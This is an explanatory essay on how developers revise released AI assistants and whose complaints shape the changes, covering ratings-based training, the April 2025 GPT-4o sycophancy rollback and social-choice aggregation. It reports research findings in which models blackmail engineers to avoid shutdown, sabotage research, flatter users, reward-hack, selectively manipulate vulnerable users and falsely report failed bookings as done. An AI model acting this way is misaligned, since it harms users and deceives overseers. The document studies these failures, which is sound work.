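# Whose complaints count when an AI assistant is changed after release

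## How a released assistant is changed and who can object

An AI assistant is a system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Grok, that answers people's questions or carries out tasks for them. Its developer, the company that trains it, can keep changing how it behaves long after release. The developer plans some of these changes itself and makes others in response to complaints. A complaint here is any objection to the assistant's behavior, from a thumbs-down under an answer to a lawsuit. The people who complain have very different stakes, and a change that satisfies some of them can give others a new reason to complain.

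Suppose a developer changes its assistant so that it no longer repeats criminal accusations against living people unless a court has convicted them. A paying user who checks business partners' backgrounds loses a service that worked last week but still pays the same price. A man whom the assistant had wrongly linked to a fraud gains protection, though he may never have opened the product. He is a third party, meaning someone who is affected by an assistant's behavior but is not the user in that conversation. A government may welcome the change as a defense of privacy, and some officials may welcome it because the assistant also no longer answers questions about ministers under investigation. A group that campaigns for fraud victims objects that the assistant now shields people whom prosecutors have been slow to charge.

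All four can complain about the same change, and no version of it will satisfy them all. The developer therefore has to decide whose complaints should influence it, how much, and by what procedure. The number of complaints alone cannot settle this, because some complaints are also claims, which have a moral or legal basis and which the developer owes the person an answer to. The man wrongly linked to a fraud has a claim even if he is the only person who complains.

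### The tools for changing behavior

Further training changes the model itself. The developer takes a model already trained on a large body of text, trains it on examples of good answers, and then has it produce its own. Each of these answers receives a score, called a reward signal, which is used to make some kinds of response more likely and others less likely. Major rounds of training take weeks or months. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a note on an OpenAI post of the same title, that the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT had received five major updates since its launch about a year earlier. The computing can be quick. In experiments by Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, each corrective training run took about 30 minutes on a single chip. It takes longer to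 find a method and check that the fix holds in new situations without damaging the model's other abilities.

Training changes many behaviors together, sometimes including ones unrelated to its target. Models that learn to write insecure computer code, for instance, can begin to give harmful advice on other subjects. A developer cannot simply remove one lesson from a model, but it can restore an earlier version if it has kept one. OpenAI began to do this three days after an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Such a rollback also discards whatever the update had improved.

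The system prompt, the instructions that the developer places ahead of every conversation, is much faster to change. An edit can take effect overnight, as OpenAI's first repair of the flattery problem did, and the developer can undo an added sentence by deleting it. But instructions in plain English are less exact than they look. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. That line sounds harmless, but an OpenAI employee said the prompt had unintended effects. A system prompt written for ChatGPT also does not govern products that other companies build on the same model with their own prompts.

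Filters and routers change how an assistant responds without changing the model itself. A filter is a separate program that scans a request or a draft answer and blocks it if it matches some category. A router sends certain requests to a different model. The developer can tighten, loosen or switch off an existing filter within hours. Filters can detect a subject fairly well and still get the context wrong, so one built to catch accusations of fraud might block both a slander and a question about a published verdict. The user sees only a refusal, or an answer in an unfamiliar style, and may be unable to tell which part of the system produced it.

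A behavior policy is the developer's written statement of how the assistant should act, and it can be as precise as language allows. OpenAI has the Model Spec, and Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has a document it calls a constitution. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update of August 18, 2026, that clarified how assistants should handle false premises and what kinds of relational interaction are appropriate with teenagers, and removed guidance meant for older models. Rewriting a paragraph is easy, and so is restoring the old one, but neither edit changes the assistant's answers until the developer trains toward it or changes the product. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company usually writes the Spec for some point between the present and three months ahead, and training may lag behind the text. Anthropic treats its document as the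 "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but *Claude's Constitution* also warns that Claude's behavior might not always match it.

The bluntest way to change a released assistant is withdrawal, in which the developer takes a whole model out of service. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, records that three GPT-5.1 models left ChatGPT on March 11, 2026. Users of a withdrawn model lose all its traits, including the ones nobody complained about, and a successor from the same company will differ from it. Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026), a comparison based on 300,000 conversations, explains that each Claude model reflects a slightly different approach to character training. A developer can reverse a withdrawal in a day or so if it still has the model and will pay to run it.

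In practice, developers combine these tools. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* lists a rollback, revised training, new system prompts and additional guardrails as responses to sycophancy. A person who complained about flattery could therefore see a quick improvement without knowing whether the developer had changed the model itself or only added an instruction to suppress the flattery.

### Who changes the written rules

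OpenAI's post of March 25, 2026 gives an unusually detailed account of how a developer revises its policy. Four recurring inputs drive most updates to the Model Spec:

- public issues and feedback, which include confusion about the text as well as failures in the models
- problems that staff notice during development and testing
- changes in the company's higher-level behavior and safety policies
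- new capabilities and products, such as agents that act on their own or services for users under 18

Only the public feedback comes directly from outsiders, though a new law or a government's demand could enter by way of the company's policies.

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Spec or propose a change, in what the company calls an open internal process. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and many more give input, from research and engineering to legal and communications. A broad set of internal "cross-functional stakeholders" then approves the final update. OpenAI does not describe any vote for users, business customers, regulators or third parties, or any duty to reply to someone who sends in an objection.

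There is a reasonable case for this arrangement. OpenAI argues that nobody can keep the full set of behaviors, the training process and the consequences in mind, so review by many departments catches problems that a single team would miss. An outside panel would have the same difficulty with less information. Outsiders already have some influence. The company reports that many changes since the first version in 2024 came from public feedback, gathered through forms, published criticism and efforts at democratic input (by February 2025 these included pilot studies with about 1,000 people). But outsiders have no assurance that their objections will count. They may also learn of changes late. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) told readers to follow updates on the Spec's website because the company would no longer announce each one in a blog post.

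OpenAI publishes the Spec partly so that people can tell whether behavior that annoys them is a fault or a deliberate choice. This helps complainants, but proving that the assistant broke a rule doesn't guarantee that its behavior will change. When training has produced behavior that conflicts with the Spec, OpenAI treats the conflict as a serious bug and adjusts either the behavior or the Spec.

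The Spec also lets some people change the assistant's behavior without complaining. Its "chain of command" puts OpenAI's instructions first, then those of businesses that build on its models (which the Spec calls "developers"), then those of users. Many rules are defaults, so a user who dislikes the assistant's tone can change it by asking. The man in the fraud example cannot do this because he is not in the conversation. He depends on rules that others have written for his benefit and on whether the model follows them.

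### Whether a fix carries over to other cases

Most complaints describe a particular case, and a developer can respond by training the model on similar cases. Anthropic's researchers tested this approach on a known failure, in which AI models in fictional dilemmas sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026, *Teaching Claude Why*). They generated tens of thousands of scenarios with a similar structure and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant refrained from misconduct. The average rate of misconduct across three tests (blackmail, sabotage of research, and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%.

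The rate of misconduct on the test fell to about 3% when the training transcripts also showed the assistant reasoning about its ethics and values, and to about 1% with a dataset almost three times as large. But training on near copies of the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits of other behavior. Kutasov and colleagues call such fixes risky because they make misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on these near copies, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with broader methods.

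One of those methods used conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. Nothing in these conversations tempts the assistant, so they are quite unlike the test. The method still matched the best result from the near copies with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and it did better on the broader audit. Much of the gain came from a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution. Without that step, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

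These experiments concern invented dilemmas, not complaints from the public, so applying their results to complaints is an inference, though it seems a fair one. If an assistant falsely states that a man committed fraud, training it on questions about him may correct its answers about him without preventing similar false claims about other people. He would stop complaining, and the developer could easily conclude that the whole problem was fixed. The Anthropic team still considers direct training sensible for narrow problems, such as one specific jailbreak (a trick for getting around a model's safeguards). But it is hard to tell whether a complaint describes a narrow problem or a symptom of something wider.

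The difficulty remained at the end of 2026. Writing for the Anthropic group that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) says in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also describes a growing need to investigate the root causes of unwanted behavior, which suggests that a developer may not know why its assistant did what people are complaining about.

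However, targeted fixes can carry over to other tests and models. Chen and colleagues had AI agents search for training methods to counter ten failures, including deception and sycophancy. The strongest methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not trained toward, in audits over several turns of conversation, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of those failures already had public tests, so the agents could try many methods and keep those that worked. A new complaint usually comes with one example and no test, so someone has to work out what kind of failure the example shows before anyone can measure whether a fix works.

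The written rules can also affect how far a repair extends. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a behavior policy before the usual alignment training. Models that then received identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which policy the documents had discussed. A change to the rules may therefore affect cases that no complainant mentioned, for better or worse.

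### Outputs, decisions and rules

A complaint can be about an output, a decision or a rule, and the remedy differs in each case. An output is a single answer or action, such as telling someone that a particular man committed fraud. A decision is something the developer does to a particular person or account, such as a ban. A rule is a policy or trained pattern that applies to everyone, such as repeating accusations that appear in newspapers.

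Decisions are the easiest to review. A ban, for example, has a date, a stated reason and a person it affects, and the developer can lift it. Outputs are harder to review because the developer cannot take back an answer that someone has already read. The assistant also writes a new answer each time, so correcting one does not guarantee that the next will be right. A complaint about an output often has to become a complaint about training or filters to be effective.

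An appeal is a request to review one past decision. The person appealing usually accepts the rule, or at least does not need to challenge it, and argues that the developer got the facts wrong or misapplied the rule. A rule revision changes the behavior policy or the training, and so changes how the assistant treats everyone. Suppose a journalist loses her account for repeatedly asking about fraud allegations. If she wins her appeal, she gets the account back, but the next journalist faces the same rule. If she persuades the developer to change the rule, the change also affects the man named in the allegations, who took no part in the dispute. A good appeals process therefore cannot replace a fair way of making rules. An appeal can be fair after hearing only one person and the developer, but a rule revision needs some way of hearing the people it will affect.

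### The groups and their channels

Business customers also have a stake, in addition to the four parties in the opening example. They build their own products on the model, so a change that pleases ChatGPT's users can break a product they have already sold, such as a background-checking service that relied on the old answers about accusations. OpenAI's *Changelog* gives them some notice, with a dated list of changes to its models and programming tools. They can also adjust many defaults in their own system prompts without asking OpenAI.

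Governments have legal powers, but officials also use informal pressure, trying to change an assistant's behavior without invoking those powers. The table lists what each group can do and why a developer might listen.

| Group | Main channels | Power behind them |
|---|---|---|
| Users, paying or not | Ratings, feedback forms, public protest, cancelled subscriptions | Revenue and continued use; ratings can also feed the reward signal |
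| Business customers | Contracts, support staff, their own system prompts | Large accounts, the option of another supplier, and authority above users in OpenAI's chain of command |
| Third parties | Report forms, lawyers' letters, complaints to regulators, lawsuits | Legal liability where a law covers the harm; otherwise little beyond publicity |
| Governments | Laws, regulators' orders, purchasing contracts, informal pressure | Fines, bans, public money, and the threat of any of these |
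| Advocacy groups and the press | Investigations, open letters, campaigns, support for lawsuits | The developer's reputation, and the ability to bring in regulators, courts or customers |

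## How user ratings change the model

A thumbs-down is the easiest complaint to make about an AI assistant, because it takes a second and the user doesn't have to give a reason. It is also one of the few complaints that can go straight into training, where it helps change how the model answers everyone, including people who liked the old answers.

### From a click to a released model

The developer first stores the user's rating with the conversation around it. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta did this with the "Love" reaction, a heart that users can attach to messages from its Meta AI chatbot. Each record held up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest request, the answer, and a 1 if the user had clicked the heart or a 0 if not. Such records don't include the reason for a rating. A thumbs-down under an answer about a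 fraud allegation could mean that the answer was false, that it was too long, or that it was true and the user didn't want to hear it.

Users leave most answers unrated. At Meta, only about 0.1% of messages received a heart. The developer therefore trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict what users would click. Meta trained its reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, and could then use it to score any answer, including ones no user had seen.

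The predicted rating is usually one score among several. OpenAI says it tries to reward answers that are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and liked by users, among other things. Staff choose these signals and decide how much each one counts. The combined score then guides the model's further training, in a stage called reinforcement learning.

The developer then runs an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the current version. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, at preferences between side-by-side answers, and at usage patterns. User approval can therefore count twice, first as a training signal and then as evidence that the training worked, so if users reward a fault, it will look like an improvement in the test.

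Other checks may still catch it. OpenAI also runs automated tests on fixed sets of questions, safety tests, and "vibe checks," in which experienced staff talk to the model. The last step is deciding whether to launch, which is hardest when the checks disagree.

### How much weight makes flattery win

A simplified version of the scoring needs only two signals. Let M be an answer's score on the main signal, U its predicted rating from users, and w the weight on users, between 0 and 1. The total reward R is

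R = (1 − w) × M + w × U

Suppose someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 in user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on users (w) | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.375 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The flattering answer ranks above the other answer once w passes 0.375. This can happen without anyone at the company deciding to favor flattery, because a small adjustment, such as raising w from 0.35 to 0.40, is enough to reverse the order of the two answers.

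The tipping point also depends on the gap between the two answers' scores on the main signal. It equals that gap divided by the sum of the gaps on both signals, here 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. If another change to training narrowed the main signal's gap to 0.1, the flattering answer would score higher overall whenever the users' signal had a weight above about 0.17. So the users' signal can gain influence even if its weight stays the same.

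Nothing in this formula represents the man whom the assistant wrongly linked to a fraud. Suppose one answer to a question about him repeats the accusation and another points out that no court has convicted him. Both score 0.7 on the main signal, but users are curious and rate the accusation 0.8 and the cautious answer 0.5. The accusation then gets the higher total whenever w, the weight on user ratings, is above zero, and the two answers tie when w is zero. These totals stay the same even if the accusation makes the man lose his job. Changing w only shifts influence between the main signal and the users.

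The accused man's interest counts only if some signal reflects it. Suppose a signal T scores how fairly an answer treats the people it describes, with 0.1 for the accusation and 0.7 for the cautious answer, and T gets a weight v taken from the main signal's share. The cautious answer now wins when 0.6 × v is greater than 0.3 × w, that is, when v is more than half of w. In practice, a main signal that rewards accuracy may already protect him to some extent, and some users would mark down an answer they knew to be slander. But he can't count on either, and he can't rate the answer himself.

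### What Meta found when it raised the weight

Han and colleagues ran nearly the same experiment on real users. They trained three versions of a Llama model with fixed weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, changing only the weight on predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3). The arithmetic above applies only loosely here, because these weights don't add up to one and the team applied each signal to its own set of prompts. Each version then answered at least a million prompts in Meta's chatbot.

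| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart as they leave a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model learned this correlation and began ending conversations. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing gibberish. Developers call this reward hacking: a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

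Hearts were so rare that the 28% increase meant going from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The drop in helpfulness, however, could affect even people who never rate a response.

Two other results matter for third parties. The reward model sometimes marked down proper refusals, because users seldom send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely helped. Meta relied on its separate safety signal to offset this bias, but safety scores still fell somewhat in both versions trained on hearts. The reward model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

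There is still a reasonable case for the method. Paid annotators follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their tastes may not match those of ordinary users. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's scores closely tracked the actual change in hearts (a correlation of 0.95), and new users who gave more hearts were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week. Han and colleagues considered the version with the lower weight a healthy balance. These figures show that a developer can predict hearts and that hearts are associated with continued use, but the experiment didn't measure whether the people who gave them were better off.

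### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had the same problem in a product with 500 million weekly users. In the spring of 2025, it was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, meant to make the model's personality feel more intuitive. Engineers combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it alone, but OpenAI later concluded that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

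OpenAI had trained models on user preferences before. Willison was surprised that the thumbs data seemed to be influencing the model in this way for the first time, after a couple of years of collection, but OpenAI's first report on the incident describes such clicks as a regular part of how it shapes behavior. Low (2025), in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, reposts a *Wall Street Journal* article by Sam Schechner and colleagues that cites people who worked on GPT-4o. They said OpenAI had trained it heavily on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day, and that some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) had given a similar warning. It found sycophancy in five assistants and traced it partly to the fact that people, and the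 models trained on their preferences, favored sycophantic answers.

The April candidate, known internally as HH, stood out in the A/B test. People in the test liked its answers better, and more of them returned every day, according to *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. HH also did well in the automated tests, though none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, tried HH and said it felt off.

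Accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the *Times* that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The difference matters because overruling a vague unease is easier to excuse than overruling specialists who had named the fault. In both accounts, OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it liked it, a decision the company has since called "the wrong call."

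The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained immediately. Fortune described a screenshot in which a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet" and GPT-4o called this "incredibly powerful." Another user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe," and GPT-4o said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

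So users' public mockery reversed a change within days that users' private ratings had helped cause. OpenAI partly explained the change in its first report, saying it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. Someone may enjoy a compliment the first time and be annoyed by the twentieth, and a rating given after the first won't show that.

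OpenAI rolled back to a version from late March, known as GG, but GG was also among "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly called too flattering. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost gains in math, science and coding.

OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior, such as deception or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. When using feedback, it planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Most of this gives OpenAI's staff better grounds for overruling ratings. Outsiders got no say in how feedback is weighted, although the company said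 it was exploring "broader, democratic feedback" on default behavior.

### What OpenAI did with ratings afterwards

The pressure to please users soon came back. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less agreeable, and enough people disliked its colder tone that OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October, OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had reduced by 65% the responses that fell short of its standards in difficult mental-health conversations. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" that same month because the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

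In December 2025 Altman told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals." According to the *Journal* article that Low reposted, the memo's example was that OpenAI should top LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors pick the better of two answers. OpenAI told the newspaper that it had adjusted its training to keep user feedback from becoming too powerful and balanced feedback with expert review and extensive testing. That may well be true, but neither of the company's reports on the April update gives the weight of the thumbs signal, so outsiders have no number to compare with later practice.

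OpenAI has tried to satisfy both camps with its later models. Fortune (2026) reported that the company developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 taking into account feedback from people who missed GPT-4o's warmth, and that users could now choose a "friendly" style and adjust the warmth themselves. These settings are a sensible way to handle disagreements about tone, since one person's choice doesn't change another person's answers. They are less useful when the complaint is that the assistant agrees with false claims. In October 2026, PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian technology report, described OpenAI as increasingly emphasizing that ChatGPT should disagree with users when there is reason to. Some users still find it as sycophantic as ever, according to TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, though the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise.

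Ratings may be a poor way to settle who is right. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of online discussions among users, found that some people who felt manipulated by flattery stopped having conversations with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. They may never have left a thumbs-down, and they would still count as satisfied because they used it daily.

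### When only a few users reward a harmful answer

Good average ratings can also hide serious harm to a small group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small, already safety-trained Llama model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, the user told a therapy chatbot about a harmful urge and approved when it encouraged them. In another, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging substance abuse and violence, and claiming that failed bookings had gone through.

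The team then changed the therapy users so that only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from hints in their background information, and gave harmful encouragement only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. It often scored no worse than before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety data to the training improved the model's test scores more than its conduct. Using another AI model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but the manipulation that remained was sometimes subtler.

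The experiment's conditions were artificial. The researchers had the vulnerable users' profiles written to imply gullibility, and they trained on user feedback alone until it stopped improving, whereas Meta and OpenAI mix it with other signals. The frequency of harm in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how often ChatGPT causes harm. But the experiment also exposes a more general weakness in A/B testing, which is that a test that compares averages can pass a model that treats 2 people in 100 badly. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of its weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That share is far too small to move an average rating, but with 800 million users it comes to 560,000 people.

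### Combining users who disagree

So far, users as a group have had a single score. Real users disagree, and the reward model has to combine their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the usual method does when people differ in ways the data doesn't record, such as income. They call these differences hidden context.

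The usual method gives each answer one score, u, chosen to best fit people's recorded choices between pairs of answers. It assumes that people prefer answer a to answer b with probability e^u(a) / (e^u(a) + e^u(b)), so a bigger gap in scores means a more predictable choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the resulting scores rank answers in the same order as a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of being preferred when paired with the other answers.

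Suppose 100 people ask an assistant about a bill they can't pay on time. It could give a brief answer, a friendly one, or one that explains an emergency aid program. The numbers in brackets show how much each answer would benefit a person in that group.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 people in a hurry | Brief (5) | Friendly (4) | Aid (3) |
| 40 people who like warmth | Friendly (5) | Aid (4) | Brief (3) |
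| 5 people with no money left | Aid (30) | Brief (2) | Friendly (1) |

The brief answer beats the friendly one by 60 to 40 and the aid answer by 55 to 45. The friendly answer beats the aid answer by 95 to 5. Across its two pairings, the brief answer gets 115 votes, the friendly answer 135 and the aid answer 50, so the reward model ranks the friendly answer first, even though the brief answer wins both of its pairings and a majority put it first. The aid answer comes last, although it would do the most good in total, with 475 points against 425 for the friendly answer and 405 for the brief one.

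The aid answer loses because each comparison records only which answer a person preferred, not how much it mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues give a similar example, in which a college-admissions assistant learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its users are well off. They also prove that no method can always recover average benefit from such comparisons, however many there are. They note that a system that catered to whoever felt most strongly could also be dangerous, so they don't treat this as simply a defect. But if the hidden differences amount to similar random noise around every answer, the usual method does rank answers by average benefit.

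The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all possible answers, and a reward model that can assign any scores. It covers side-by-side choices like the ones ChatGPT collects, but not individual thumbs-down ratings, which don't compare one answer with another. Under a Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences, so an organized group could try to use its ratings to steer a model.

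### Other ways to count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that disagreement stays visible. They tested it on data that mixed judgments of helpfulness with judgments of harmlessness. On a set of jailbreak prompts, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. A version of their model that scored each answer by the low end of its range preferred the harmful response 13% of the time and was only slightly worse at recognizing helpful answers. This caution suits cases where the disputed answer is dangerous, but it could make things worse for the five people who need the answer about emergency aid if that is the one in dispute.

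Another proposal gives more power to majorities. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) recommends a rule that picks the answer that beats every other in head-to-head votes, if there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the leading answers, with carefully set odds. An existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, approximates this rule. In the example above, the rule would choose the brief answer, so the people who need the aid information still would not get it. It would, however, prevent an odd effect of the Borda count, in which adding an option that finishes last can change the winner. Without the aid answer, the brief answer would have won by 60 to 40, but with it the friendly answer wins. Adding near copies of an answer can also change the winner, as the review *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026)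 notes.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares the two methods by average benefit. Its measure, distortion, is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit a training method delivers in the worst case, so 1 is perfect. Distortion depends on β, which describes how reliably people's choices follow their real interests. When β is large, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2, and no method can do better if each user supplies one comparison. The usual method's distortion is at least about β, roughly twice as high. In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original, and under that constraint the usual method's distortion can grow exponentially with β, or without limit if the pairs of answers are chosen in certain ways. These are worst-case results, not forecasts for any particular assistant.

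A third approach aims to align the model in proportion to the population's preferences. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) takes this approach because always choosing the answer with the highest Borda score can't reflect a lack of consensus. An assistant that followed this idea literally would explain the aid program about one time in 20, though not necessarily to the people who had run out of money. Asking users about their situation before answering would probably help them more than any of these voting rules.

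The most recent result is less favorable to the usual method. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that a reward model that has to compute scores from an answer's features, rather than assign them freely, can rank answer B above answer A even though every voter prefers A. (The voters in the paper are principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but the mathematics is the same for people.) This can happen when voters disagree about many other pairs, because the model has to compromise, and pairs that are more common or differ more sharply have more influence on the result. The problem remains in the more flexible reward models the paper examines, which are polynomials of fixed degree and small neural networks.

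The proposed remedy is to change the data. In an idealized setting where the comparisons cover every kind of difference between answers evenly, and the differences are equally large, the model respects unanimous preferences again. Real comparisons are far less even because they depend on what people happen to ask and which two answers the developer chooses to show them. The developer may never show users two answers that differ only in how they treat someone outside the conversation.

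## What the number of complaints does and does not show

Ratings and complaints come only from people who take the trouble to send them. If one group of users complains much more than another, the assistant may be treating that group worse, but the group may also just be larger or quicker to complain. In the simplest case, the number of complaints is the product of three things:

complaints = people exposed × share of them harmed × share of the harmed who report it

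Suppose an assistant sometimes gives the wrong deadline for claiming a housing benefit. Group A asks in the country's main language, and Group B asks in a minority language, in which the assistant makes the mistake more often.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People exposed | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Share harmed | 1% | 5% |
| People harmed | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of the harmed who report it | 5% | 0.5% |
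| Complaints | 500 | 25 |

Group A sends 20 times as many complaints as group B, although only twice as many of its members have been harmed by missing the deadline. Adjusting for the size of the groups doesn't solve the problem. Group A sends one complaint per 2,000 users and group B one per 4,000, so group B looks half as badly off, although its members are five times as likely to be harmed.

The formula also assumes that everyone who complains has suffered harm and complains only once. Repeated and fake complaints raise the count further.

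Official counts of complaints about assistants are very small. Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about ChatGPT from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and found 93, some of them about cancelling a subscription. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users. Even if all 93 complaints described real harm, the number of people harmed could be about 190, if half of them complained to the FTC, or 186,000, if one in 2,000 did. FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* counted about 200 complaints about the major AI companies in the FTC's database. The FTC doesn't answer each complaint, but uses them to spot trends and decide what to investigate, which is more cautious than treating them as a measure of harm.

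### What duplicate reports reveal

Cities have the same problem with reports of fallen branches and potholes. A neighborhood that reports few of them may have good streets or residents who don't call. *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (Liu, Bhandaram and Garg, 2022) separates these explanations by using duplicates, which are further reports of an incident the city already knows about. It also proves that the two can't be told apart from reports alone if the city discards the duplicates.

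The first report shows that an incident exists, and the researchers then count how many more people report it before an inspector arrives. Suppose inspectors reach three fallen branches 2, 3 and 5 days after the first report of each, and 1, 1 and 3 more people call before they arrive. That makes 5 further reports in 10 days, or 0.5 a day. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the researchers can estimate the average wait between a branch falling and the first call as 1 / 0.5, or two days, without knowing when any branch fell.

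Liu and colleagues applied a fuller version of this method, which adjusts for the type and severity of each incident, to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees. The first report of a dangerous tree in poor condition took an average of 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For damage to roots, sewers or sidewalks, it took about 111 days in Manhattan and 221 in Queens. Some neighborhoods reported comparable incidents three times as fast as others. Reporting was faster where residents were richer, more educated and more often white, and population density did not explain these differences.

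A simple count would not have revealed this, because areas with higher reporting rates had, if anything, slightly fewer reported incidents per tree. Late reports also delay the city's response, because it can't send anyone until somebody calls. The most dangerous incidents typically took up to 2 days to resolve in Manhattan and 14 in Queens, measured from when they occurred, though slower inspections and repairs account for part of that gap.

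Some of the associations between demographics and reporting differed between Chicago and New York. An AI developer therefore couldn't safely assume that reporting rates from one country or product apply to another.

The method works for public incidents that several people can come across separately. Liu and colleagues say it does not easily handle private ones, such as bed bugs in an apartment. Most conversations with an assistant are also private, since only one user sees the answer and no one else can independently report it. But thousands of users may separately notice that an assistant refuses to discuss an election or repeats the same false story about a celebrity, just as many people may notice the same pothole. A developer that logged the time and source of each report could estimate how quickly different groups report a fault. The estimate would become unreliable once a post about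 the fault went viral, because people would no longer be reporting it independently.

### Many complaints from a few people

Airports keep unusually detailed records of who complains, and *Airport Noise NIMBYism* (Dourado and Russell, 2016) collected them for large US airports. In 2015, Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received 8,760 noise complaints, of which 6,852 (78%) came from two people in one house, almost 19 a day. In Denver that year, only 42 households complained, and one person living 30 miles from the airport sent 3,555 of the 4,870 complaints.

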